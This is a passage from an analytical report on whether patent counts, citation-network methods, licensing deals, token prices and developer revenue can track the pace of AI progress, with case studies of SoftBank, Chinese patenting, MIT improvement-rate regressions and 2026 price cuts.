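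This helps explain why State Grid, an electricity company, ranks above Alphabet. WIPO links State Grid's patents to running the network, predicting equipment failures and planning new infrastructure. Such patents are evidence that generative AI is spreading through the economy, but their number could grow for years without any improvement in the best models.

### The SoftBank case

SoftBank probably filed most of its 2023 applications in the second half of the year, since they became public only in 2025. Applications from the first half would normally have become public by the end of 2024.

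WIPO attributes the surge to SoftBank's AI strategy, including its Japanese computing centres, its own Japanese language model, the Stargate data-centre project in the United States and its investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's Japanese computing platform for generative AI fits the dates, since it started running in October 2023. But the company first invested in OpenAI in 2024 and announced Stargate with its partners in January 2025. Both came too late to have produced patent applications in 2023, although they may reflect the same ambition.

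A staff contest may be another source of SoftBank's patent applications. In *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution*, Masayoshi Son (2023), SoftBank's founder and chief executive, reported that the company had asked employees across the group for ways to use generative AI. It received about 52,000 suggestions in ten days in May and June 2023. If SoftBank had turned one in 17 of them into a patent application, that would account for all of its applications. Son also reported that he had come up with about 630 inventions himself in eight months, though he expected most of them to be duds.

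By December 2023, the contest was running every month and had collected more than 110,000 ideas, two SoftBank executives reported in *ソフトバンクのAI取組み* ("SoftBank's AI Initiatives") (Makizono and Tamba, 2023). Some employees had gone on to build prototypes.

However, SoftBank's own statements don't establish a link between the staff contest and the patents. Son said the contest was meant to raise productivity, create businesses and address social problems. Makizono and Tamba presented it as a way to encourage AI use and improve employees' IT skills, and SoftBank Group (2024) also described it as promoting AI use. None of these descriptions mentions patenting the entries.

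The closest evidence comes from the rules of a later student contest, which SoftBank ran from August to October 2025 with a first prize of 10 million yen. Entrants transferred the right to patent their ideas to SoftBank Group. Its intellectual property staff could then file applications naming the entrants as inventors and add examples to strengthen them. If SoftBank later licensed or sold a patent, the inventor would receive a third of any profit.

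By 2025, SoftBank had a procedure for turning contest ideas into patent applications. But the student entries came too late to be among the patents published that year, and the rules don't show that SoftBank treated its employees' 2023 ideas the same way. A link between the staff contest and the patents is plausible but unproven.

Whatever produced them, SoftBank's filings distort Japan's figures far more than the world's, which still show growth of about 85% in 2025 without them. For Japan, WIPO reports growth from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, or 210% a year. SoftBank accounts for about 2,978 of the 2025 families, assuming that nearly all of its recent ones came out that year. Without them, Japan's yearly growth was

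√(857 ÷ 398) − 1 ≈ 47%

The corresponding figure for the world without SoftBank is 57%. One company's filings in one year therefore determine whether Japan is the fastest-growing of the main countries or grows more slowly than the world as a whole.

In 2025, SoftBank's employees created more than 2.5 million AI agents in ten weeks, according to SoftBank (2025). That number shows impressive participation, but it is little evidence of how good the agents were. The company's patent count has the same limitation.

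### China's volume and its strength

Chinese inventors accounted for about three-quarters of the generative AI patent families published worldwide in 2024 and 2025 (more than 43,000 of roughly 56,700). Chinese applicants usually file only at home, but their patents can still be valuable, since China is a huge market and a company has little reason to pay for protection in countries where it doesn't expect to sell.

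Government incentives have inflated Chinese patent counts in the past. Local governments subsidised applications, and owning patents still helps companies qualify for a lower tax rate. Dang and Motohashi (2015) estimated in *Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?* that subsidy programmes had raised the count by more than 30%. They also found that companies with more patents tended to spend more on research, so the count still contained useful information.

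Subsidies probably explain less of the recent growth. In 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June and to phase out rewards for granted patents by 2025. Most of the families published in 2024 and 2025 were filed after the first deadline.

The average Chinese AI patent seems to have less influence than the average American one. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) studied AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023 and found that about 37% of the Chinese patents had no citations from later patents, compared with 15% of the American ones. South Korea's share was about 40%, though few people would conclude from this that its technology is weak.

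There is also evidence that China has real technical strength. *Owning the Intelligence* compared the mix of technologies in each country's AI patents on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The United States and China scored 0.78, while the average pair of countries scored 0.34, so Chinese companies are not filling their portfolios with patents in unrelated fields. In the first two years after publication, Chinese patents received their first citations about as quickly as Japanese and European ones. R1 is stronger evidence than the patent data because people could test the model directly.

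Patent rankings can miss frontier developers within China too. Tencent, Ping An and Baidu have the most generative AI patents in the country, but DeepSeek, which is not in WIPO's top 25, nearly matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025.

### Can a better count correct the ranking?

One way to correct patent rankings is to credit patents to the company that controls them. *Owning the Intelligence* lists two Baidu companies separately, with 4,372 and 1,940 AI patents. Their combined total of 6,312 moves Baidu from third place to second, behind IBM's 9,138. The Cayman Islands, a tax haven, has 1,753 AI patents, more than Israel or Sweden, because companies register there.

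Grouping patents by parent company removes some of these oddities, but China and the United States still lead. It also can't explain why OpenAI's patent ranking differs from its standing in AI. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors but doesn't control it, and ownership databases don't include inventions that OpenAI has kept secret.

Counting only granted patents removes applications that examiners reject or companies abandon. By this measure, IBM has twice as many AI patents for 2010 to 2023 as Tencent, the next company in the ranking, but it is tenth in WIPO's narrower generative AI ranking. IBM has done AI research for decades and patents heavily, but it doesn't train the most capable models.

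Some countries also take longer than others to grant patents. Yasuda (2025), in *特許庁の最近の取組について* ("Recent Initiatives of the Japan Patent Office"), gives average times to grant in 2023 of 14.0 months in Japan, 16.0 in China and 24.8 in the United States. The offices don't all measure from the same point. Japan's figure, for example, is measured from the applicant's request for examination, which can come up to three years after filing. A ranking based on recent grants therefore partly reflects how long each patent office takes.

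A trademark protects a name or logo, and companies usually apply for one when they bring a product to market. *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data* (Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues, 2026) searched the product descriptions in trademark applications for AI terms. Among Italian firms between 2014 and 2023, it found 215 with AI trademarks and 35 with AI patents. Only four had both, so the two measures identify almost entirely different companies.

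Trademarks become public sooner than patents, and trademark offices often update their records daily. Trademarks also cover service companies that rarely patent anything. But the Italian firm with the most AI trademarks was Mundys, which runs motorways and airports, followed by an energy supplier. A trademark also stays the same when the product improves. Anthropic can use the name Claude for a weak model and for a much stronger successor without a new filing. Trademarks are useful for tracking how AI spreads through the economy, but they are a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

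An international patent family is one published in two or more jurisdictions. Filing in each extra country costs money, so counting only these families removes many patents that their owners consider unimportant. It also makes the recent patent boom look much smaller.

| Generative AI families | 2023 | 2025 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14,080 | 37,808 | 169% |
| International | 1,931 | 3,297 | 71% |
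| International share | 14% | 9% | – |

The lower growth rate is probably closer to the growth in commercially important inventions, but it is somewhat too low because some families from 2025 will become international later, while most of those from 2023 have already had time to do so. Companies usually file at home first, and those that use the international application system can often wait 30 months before choosing individual countries. This correction also gives more weight to companies that sell abroad and, like every other patent count, leaves out trade secrets.

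**Citations.** When a new patent builds on an earlier one, the applicant or examiner may cite the earlier patent, so frequently cited patents have probably influenced later work. The table uses figures from *Owning the Intelligence* for AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023. It counts only citations among the five places shown, which receive about 93% of citations worldwide.

| | AI patents | Citations received | Citations from the other four | Citations per patent |
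|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,371 | 1,042,017 | 282,701 | 13.0 |
| China | 220,463 | 634,169 | 43,552 | 2.9 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 198,219 | 120,943 | 5.4 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 119,129 | 70,612 | 3.1 |
| European Union | 16,689 | 119,061 | 99,563 | 7.1 |

The United States ranks first by total citations and China second, which matches their positions in frontier AI much better than the number of patents does. The two usual refinements make the ranking worse, because China comes last if we count only foreign citations or if we divide citations by the number of patents. Using either measure to rank countries by AI capability would have put China behind South Korea and the European Union shortly before DeepSeek released R1.

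The average is misleading because the frontier depends on a country's best work. If a country with a thousand excellent inventions also files a hundred thousand poor ones, its average falls, but the excellent ones are just as valuable. Foreign citations depend on language and on where companies sell, as well as on quality. Applicants in the United States must disclose relevant earlier patents that they know about, which lengthens their reference lists. This favours American patents, since inventors tend to cite their own country's work.

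Other measures of patent quality don't settle the matter. *Owning the Intelligence* cites research showing that citations, renewals and stock-market reactions generally identify different patents as good.

Of the five corrections, total citations come closest to tracking capability, but only for ranking countries. They are far too slow for measuring the pace of progress because AI patents take about ten years to collect most of their citations. International families are the best choice for recent years because they filter out many minor inventions and take less time to accumulate, but in 2023 they still would not have shown that OpenAI had built GPT-4.

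## Can patent data predict how fast a technology will improve?

Patent data can help predict which technologies will improve quickly, but the useful information is in how patents cite one another rather than in how many there are. Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and his colleagues developed a way to estimate a technology's yearly rate of improvement from these citations. The method separates fast-improving technologies from slow ones fairly well, but its estimate for a single technology can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and nobody has properly checked its estimates for AI.

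### What fast-improving technologies have in common

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, so that

q(t) = q₀ × e^(kt)

where q is performance, t is time in years and k is the improvement rate. Performance doubles every 0.693/k years. The rate k is not the same as the yearly percentage gain. If k is 0.35, performance rises by 42% a year and doubles about every two years, and if k is 1, it rises by 172%.

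*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) collected values of k for 28 technologies, each with its own measure of performance, such as watts per dollar for solar panels or transistors per chip for processors. It then compared k with ten statistics on each technology's US patents from 1976 to 2013, including these four:

| Patent statistic | Correlation with k |
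|---|---|
| Number of patents | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Share of citations that go to scientific papers and similar sources | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Average age of the patents cited | −0.59 |
| Average citations received within three years | 0.76 |

Technologies improved faster if their patents built on recent inventions and other inventors soon built on those patents. The number of patents was a poor predictor of how fast a technology improved, perhaps because every field borrows heavily from inventions in other fields.

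Their best formula combined early citations (c) with the patents' average year of publication (y):

k = 0.141c + 0.0155y − 31.197

The equation explains 64% of the variance in k between technologies (R² = 0.64). For the average technology in the sample (c = 2.96, y = 2000.7), it predicts a k of 0.23, which matches the actual average. The coefficients come from *Correction* (Benson and Magee, 2016). The original paper rounded 0.0155 up to 0.02, and with that figure the equation would predict that the average technology improves about 11,000-fold a year.

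The formula isn't safe to use on today's AI patents because it includes a term for their average year. If a field's patents dated from 2023 on average, that term would raise its predicted rate of improvement by 0.35 relative to the average technology in the sample, regardless of citations, and 0.35 is about the rate at which computer chips improved.

### From centrality to a doubling time

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) replaced both statistics with the centrality of a technology's patents in the whole US citation network. The method has five steps.

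1. **Choose the patents.** Analysts take patents that fall into both a relevant US class and a relevant international class. For milling machines, these are US class 409 and international class B23C.
2. **Measure centrality.** This is the number of citation paths that run through a patent: the paths that reach it from earlier patents multiplied by the paths that lead on to later ones. A patent with 20 paths in and 30 out scores 600. One with the same 30 paths out but only one in scores 30.
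3. **Correct for field and age.** Some fields cite more than others, and old patents have had longer to collect citations. A computer therefore shuffles the citations 1,000 times, keeping the number between each pair of classes and years the same, and compares the patent's real centrality with its shuffled average. It then ranks the result among patents granted in the same year, which gives a score from 0 to 1.
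4. **Allow for new patents.** A patent granted last month has few citations, so the method uses the average score of the patents it cites.
5. **Average and fit.** The average score for the whole technology, μ, goes into a regression fitted to 30 technologies with known rates.

The regression, as Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) give it in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, is

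k = e^(6.22μ − 4.97) × e^(σ²/2)

They describe σ as the standard deviation of the technology's centrality scores. That can't be quite right, because the second factor raises the published estimates by 11% to 17%, and some of those increases are larger than any set of scores between 0 and 1 would allow. σ more likely reflects the scatter of the 30 technologies around the fitted line.

Processor chips have an average score of 0.648 in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). The first factor is then e^(−0.94), or 0.39, and the second raises the result to 0.436 per year. At that rate, the transistor count of chips should double every 0.693/0.436 = 1.6 years, or 19 months. The measured rate was 0.363, which means the count doubled every 23 months.

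That is one of the better results. The table gives a few others from the same data.

| Technology | Measured k | Predicted k | Measured doubling time | Predicted doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 | 19 months | 18 months |
| Processor chips | 0.363 | 0.436 | 23 months | 19 months |
| Electronic computation (calculations per second) | 0.330 | 1.020 | 25 months | 8 months |
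| Genome sequencing (base pairs per dollar) | 0.293 | 0.124 | 28 months | 67 months |
| Batteries (energy per kilogram) | 0.070 | 0.121 | 10 years | 6 years |

Across all 30 technologies, the median prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and nine are wrong by a factor of more than two. The regression was fitted to these same technologies, so errors on new ones are probably larger.

Triulzi and colleagues guarded against a chance fit by training the regression on a random half of the technologies and testing it on the other half, repeating this 100 times for each year of data. Centrality predicted improvement more reliably than the other statistics they tried. It accounts for 64% of the variation in improvement rates, the same share as the earlier two-part formula.

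### What the method predicts for software and AI

Most technologies have no long record of measured performance, so a patent-based estimate would be useful. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 fields and applied the method to each. The 20 fields with the fastest estimated improvement were all in software. The number of patents in a field explained only about 2% of the variation in its estimated rate.

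According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the estimates range from 2% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 216% for a field of software that exchanges information across several channels. More than 80% of fields improve by less than 25% a year. Singh and colleagues state their rates as values of k, so 216% should mean that performance grows almost ninefold a year, not the little over threefold that an ordinary percentage would imply.

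Rezazadegan and colleagues applied the method to 19,978 US patents on AI granted up to September 2020. The table shows some of their estimates, converted to the same units as the measured rates in earlier sections.

| | k | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicted from patents* | | | |
| Natural language generation | 1.96 | 7.1× | 4 months |
| Predictive analytics | 1.38 | 4.0× | 6 months |
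| Rule-based machine learning | 0.92 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Robotics | 0.59 | 1.8× | 14 months |
| Computer vision | 0.47 | 1.6× | 18 months |
| *Measured* | | | |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 0.40 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency (common estimates) | 1.1 to 2.3 | 3× to 10× | 4 to 8 months |
| METR's time horizons, models since 2023 | 1.93 | 6.9× | 4 months |

The predicted rates of improvement look broadly right. They are higher for software fields than for chips, as in the measured data, and lower for fields that depend on physical machines than for those that handle text. Language generation ranks first, based on patents granted more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

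The close match between language generation and METR's time horizons is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate doesn't specify what should double every four months. It could be the length of task a model completes, the text it produces per dollar or something else. For chips, the method predicts the number of transistors because somebody chose that measure, but nobody has chosen one for language generation. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by points rather than multiples, so it has no doubling time. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge that checking their results is "tricky" without an agreed measure of AI performance.

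They also found that neural networks and deep learning, the methods behind every leading model, had a below-average improvement rate for an AI technique. Rule-based machine learning, which looks for separate rules that hold in different parts of a dataset, ranked first. They defended the result by arguing that deep learning uses too much energy, is hard to explain and needs computing power faster than the industry can supply it. They cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost $4.6 million. Developers have since spent far more, and their models have kept improving.

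The method rates deep learning's applications separately, so the high score for language generation partly makes up for the low score for the technique. But anyone who used these estimates in 2020 to choose a research programme would have chosen badly. Averaging probably contributed to the technique's low score, because deep learning has far more patents than rule-based learning and a smaller share of them are central. The less central patents pull down its average, much as minor patents pull down China's citations per patent.

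### Fitting growth curves to patent counts

A more common way to forecast from patents is to extend the count itself. Rusek, Kleszcz and Cabellos-Aparicio (2022), in *Bayesian inference of spatial and temporal relations in AI patents*, did this for the European Union and the United Kingdom, where they found 10,759 AI patent families published between 1990 and September 2021. They assumed that the running total follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

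N(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/s))

N is the total so far, L is the ceiling it approaches, t₀ is the date when patenting is fastest, and s sets how stretched out the curve is. One curve fitted poorly, so they added a second, linking the first to older AI methods and the second to deep learning. The two ceilings add up to 50,288 patent families, almost five times the number found. Deep learning would account for about 44,100 of these, and its patenting would begin to slow in the third quarter of 2024.

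The trouble is that they fitted the curves to patents published before September 2020, when the deep-learning curve had climbed only about a tenth of the way to its ceiling. The early part of a logistic curve is almost the same as plain exponential growth:

N(t) ≈ L × e^((t − t₀)/s)

This expression doesn't change if L doubles and t₀ moves later by s × ln 2 (about 15 months here). Very different ceilings therefore fit the early data almost equally well. The first row below uses the published deep-learning curve, and the other two double and quadruple its ceiling.

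| Ceiling (families) | Patenting is fastest in | Total by September 2018 | Total by September 2020 | Total by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44,100 | July 2024 | 1,670 | 4,650 | 33,500 |
| 88,200 | October 2025 | 1,700 | 4,910 | 54,000 |
| 176,400 | February 2027 | 1,720 | 5,050 | 77,900 |

The lowest and highest curves differ by only 9% when the data stop, but six years later one total is more than twice the other. Statistical fitting can identify a best curve, but only by assuming that patenting follows a logistic curve almost exactly. Rusek and colleagues' model gives the July 2024 date a standard deviation of 24 days, but they warn that their forecast intervals are probably too narrow.

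Rusek and colleagues' first curve levels off at about 6,200 patent families. A forecaster who had fitted it perfectly before deep learning took off would have predicted that ceiling, but the real total had passed 10,000 by 2021. They accept that another new technology could start another curve, and that nobody can predict when.

The forecast slowdown hasn't appeared in the worldwide figures. WIPO's count of published AI patent families grew by about 38% a year between 2023 and 2025. Most of that growth may have come from outside Europe, so European patenting could still have slowed. Even a correct forecast of patenting would have been misleading as a forecast of AI progress, because the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024, the year patenting was supposed to peak.

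### Can the citation method work for frontier AI?

Magee's approach avoids this problem because it doesn't need a ceiling and doesn't treat patenting as progress. But it still depends on patents, and frontier developers keep most of their best methods secret.

Benson and Magee argued that unpatented inventions matter less than one might expect. They simulated the errors in their measured rates of improvement and found that even a perfect theory would explain only 80% to 84% of the differences between technologies. Measurement error could therefore account for about half of what their formula left unexplained, and several other causes could account for the rest. This argument works well for technologies such as chips and medical scanners, whose makers patent heavily, but it doesn't show that the formula would still be accurate for a field whose leading companies stopped filing patents.

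Citations also take years to build up. Step 4 partly solves this, because the list of patents that a new patent cites doesn't change after it is granted. Rezazadegan and colleagues chose this version to avoid dropping every patent filed after 2017. Another approach is to predict the missing citations. In *Dynamic technology impact analysis*, Seol, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 10,851 battery patents to forecast how often later patents would cite each one. The model used 44 facts available at registration, such as the number of inventors and claims.

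Neither approach shortens the wait for the patent itself, and both rely on the past. A patent's score in step 4 depends entirely on older patents, so a new method that builds little on them would look unimportant. Much of the work behind today's language models appeared in research papers, which this network doesn't include.

The regression covers 30 technologies, including aircraft, electric motors and hybrid corn, but no AI methods. Only three (corn, milling machines and wind turbines) have performance data from after 2009. Some technologies also have very few measurements, with only five each for 3D printing and fuel cells.

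The random-halves test shows that a formula trained on some technologies works for others in the same group. The fastest measured rate in that group was 0.65, for optical telecommunications, and Rezazadegan and colleagues' estimate for language generation is three times that.

A field needs an average centrality of about 0.89 to reach 1.96, but the highest in the regression is 0.78. That score belongs to electronic computation, for which the formula predicted three times the true rate. One bad result doesn't prove that the formula always overestimates at the top of its range, but electronic computation is the closest test available for AI software.

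The assumption that k is constant is an even bigger limitation for tracking the pace of AI progress. The method explains why chips improve faster than batteries, but it was not designed to detect when a technology speeds up, as AI did in 2024.

The estimates are also too imprecise to improve on a measured trend. If the true rate for language generation lay within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, k could be between 1.3 and 2.9, and performance could grow between 14-fold and 360-fold in two years. METR's time horizons give a much narrower range for software tasks. The citation method is more useful for a technology with many patents and no performance record, where even a rough estimate is better than a count of patents.

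## How is AI intellectual property turned into money, and what do prices and revenue reveal?

AI developers earn most of their money by charging customers to use models kept on servers the developers control. Some also license their technology, and other companies earn money from AI patents or from data that developers want for training. These prices and revenues become public much sooner than patents do. But only the price of access is closely tied to the technology, and it mostly shows how quickly older abilities get cheaper.

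### What buyers pay for

Customers usually pay for access to a model by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's launch price as $10 per million tokens the customer sends and $50 per million tokens the model writes. These payments have to cover the computing power used for each answer and the cost of developing the model.

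Microsoft has a broader licence to OpenAI's technology. The agreement the two companies announced in October 2025 let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The licence was part of a package that also included a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, a share of OpenAI's revenue and a large cloud contract. Because the licence had no separate price, outsiders can't work out what the technology alone was worth.

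Patent deals are often just as hard to price. Singular Computing, a small American company, accused Google of using its patented designs in Google's AI chips and asked for $1.67 billion. Google denied the accusation, and the companies settled in January 2024 without disclosing the terms. Such settlements usually include a licence. Even if the companies had published a figure, it would have reflected the strength of the legal case, and the chips in dispute were already several years old.

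Some licences are mainly a way to hire people. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million. Of this, $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to its models and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft already had OpenAI's stronger models, so it probably wanted the staff more than the licence. Google's reported $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI that August also combined a licence with hiring, and brought Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, back to Google. Such prices are better evidence of how scarce top researchers are than of how fast AI is improving.

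### Data licences and legal risk

In May 2025 Amazon agreed to pay the New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. The deal lets Amazon train models on the newspaper's articles and recipes, and show summaries and extracts in products such as Alexa. It also protects Amazon from a lawsuit like the one the newspaper had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, so the fee doesn't show how much the data alone is worth.

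Anthropic's settlement with book authors is a clearer case. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that training on books was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. With about 482,000 books involved, a jury could have awarded from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

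If a lawful copy costs $15, Anthropic could have bought every book covered by its $1.5 billion settlement for about $7 million. A model learns the same thing from a lawful copy as from an unlawful one, so nearly all of the settlement was the price of legal risk. It covered only past conduct and included no licence for future training. Anthropic would have paid about as much if its models had been improving half as fast.

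Data licences could become a better indicator if courts settled what developers may use for free. Fees would then depend more on how much a developer expected the data to improve its model.

### How fast does a given ability get cheaper?

To estimate the price of AI ability, Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by token prices at the time. They counted tokens because reasoning models can be cheap per token but write far more of them. They then tracked only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

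Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar rough range of five- to tenfold. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score that December. Adjusted for the models' different token prices, the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to 5.2-fold a year.

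In September 2026, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the ability. Epoch AI now considers that range poor evidence, partly because it did not account for reasoning models.

Other studies have found slower falls. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. They found that the price of a given level of quality fell about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found a fall of about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold. For completed tasks, Zhu could not establish that quality-adjusted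 prices had fallen at all.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the estimates describe different customers. Gundlach and colleagues' main figures apply to a customer who always switches to the best bargain. When they included every model, the price decline on science questions shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. A customer who never switches gains very little, since the price of an unchanged model fell by about 7% a year in Zhu's data.

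How fast prices fall also depends on the level of ability. On science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Leaked test questions also make cheap new models look better than they are. When Zhu removed six benchmark anchors that might have leaked, the estimated rate fell by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of the methods, which is about as large as the main estimate itself.

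Measured price changes also depend on which tokens an index counts. Anthropic charged the same input and output prices for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, but cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. Coding agents reread the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf estimates that this accounts for 96% to 99% of their token costs. On that estimate, the bill for such work fell by almost three-quarters, while an index of input and output prices would have shown no change.

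### A model's commercial half-life

If the price of a given ability falls F-fold a year, a model that never improves has to get cheaper at the same rate to remain competitive. The time it takes for its price to halve, in months, is

h = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln F

Suppose a new model earns $100 million a month at first, and its use stays constant while its price falls steadily by a factor of F each year. Its total revenue can never exceed $100 million × 12 ÷ ln F.

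| Estimate | Yearly fall | Half-life | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 1.7× | 16 months | $2.4 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.3× | 7 months | $1.0 billion |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | 5.3× | 5 months | $720 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 11.7× | 3.4 months | $490 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13× | 3.2 months | $470 million |

If the model cost $1 billion to develop, its revenue would comfortably cover that cost only at the slowest rate, even before subtracting the cost of serving customers.

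Zhang and colleagues also tracked real models on OpenRouter, where a frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell to about 4% after a year. That half-life is close to the shortest in the table, but price cuts explain almost none of the decline. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share, and developers rarely changed the posted price of an existing model.

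A model's revenue doesn't necessarily fall when its market share does. OpenRouter's paid market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. Among models still on sale at the end of that year, the median one earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the biggest developers, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the drop would have been 67% to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as those developers.

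Their explanation of the loss suggests a more direct indicator of pace:

d = β × g

Here d is the rate at which a model loses share, β is how strongly customers respond to capability, and g is how fast rivals' models improve. If β stays the same and models start to lose share twice as fast, rivals must be improving twice as fast. The data are weekly, so forecasters would see the change long before it appeared in patents.

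But β varies between uses. A frontier model's market share had a half-life of nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and did not fall in translation. If customers shifted from role-play to programming, models would lose share faster on average without any change in the pace of progress. Estimating β also requires capability scores, so this indicator can't replace them.

### Why prices fall

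Gundlach and colleagues separated three causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so they assumed that its price stays close to the cost of serving it. They divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware costs to estimate the effect of better algorithms. They attributed any extra fall across all models to competition. The three factors multiply:

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
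|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3× | 11.7× |

Algorithms contributed about the same in both cases, and competition explains nearly all of the difference between the totals. The split is rough, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the algorithmic factor on science questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses that factor, notes that it comes from only two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period. "Algorithms" here also includes training a small model on a large one's answers, so part of the fall in prices is a delayed result of earlier spending on large models.

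The table has no separate row for subsidy, which is hard to distinguish from the other causes, as the price cuts of 2026 show. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%, three weeks after introducing it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits years of efficiency gains, including recent work by a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol rewrote software that helped cut its own serving cost by 20%, and its experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient.

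If Luna had benefited fully from both gains, its costs would have fallen by about 30%. OpenAI could already have factored most of its older gains into the launch price, so much of the price cut probably came from a lower profit margin. Axios mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Woolf notes that at its old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that the rivalry continued in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other.

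This one price cut had a large effect on measured progress. OpenAI says Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6 cents on the dollar, almost a 17-fold fall. If that uses the new price, the figure at the launch price would have been 30 cents, a 3.3-fold fall.

Investors may have paid for some of the discount. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. The loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells access for less than it costs to provide, because developers also spend heavily on future models. Investors are less likely to have subsidized Anthropic's cuts, because the company had an adjusted operating margin of 15%. Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power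 than the model it replaced.

Even a well-measured fall in prices doesn't measure progress at the frontier. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year while older abilities got cheaper. Analysts also can't measure how fast an ability gets cheaper until one model has reached it and a cheaper one has matched it, so they always measure the price fall after the advance.

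### Does revenue follow capability, adoption or computing power?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew almost threefold over the same period, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table shows revenue in billions of dollars, with first-quarter figures calculated from the reported growth rates.

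| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.8 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth | – | 144% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Growth | – | 18% | almost 50% |
| Combined | 10.4 | 18.3 | 27.0 |
| Growth | – | 75% | 47% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue levels aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80.

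The two companies together added slightly more revenue in the third quarter ($8.7 billion) than in the second ($7.9 billion), although Anthropic's figures alone suggest a sharp slowdown. Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. Without the $600 million in price cuts and discounts, its growth would have been about 52%, assuming customers had used the models just as much.

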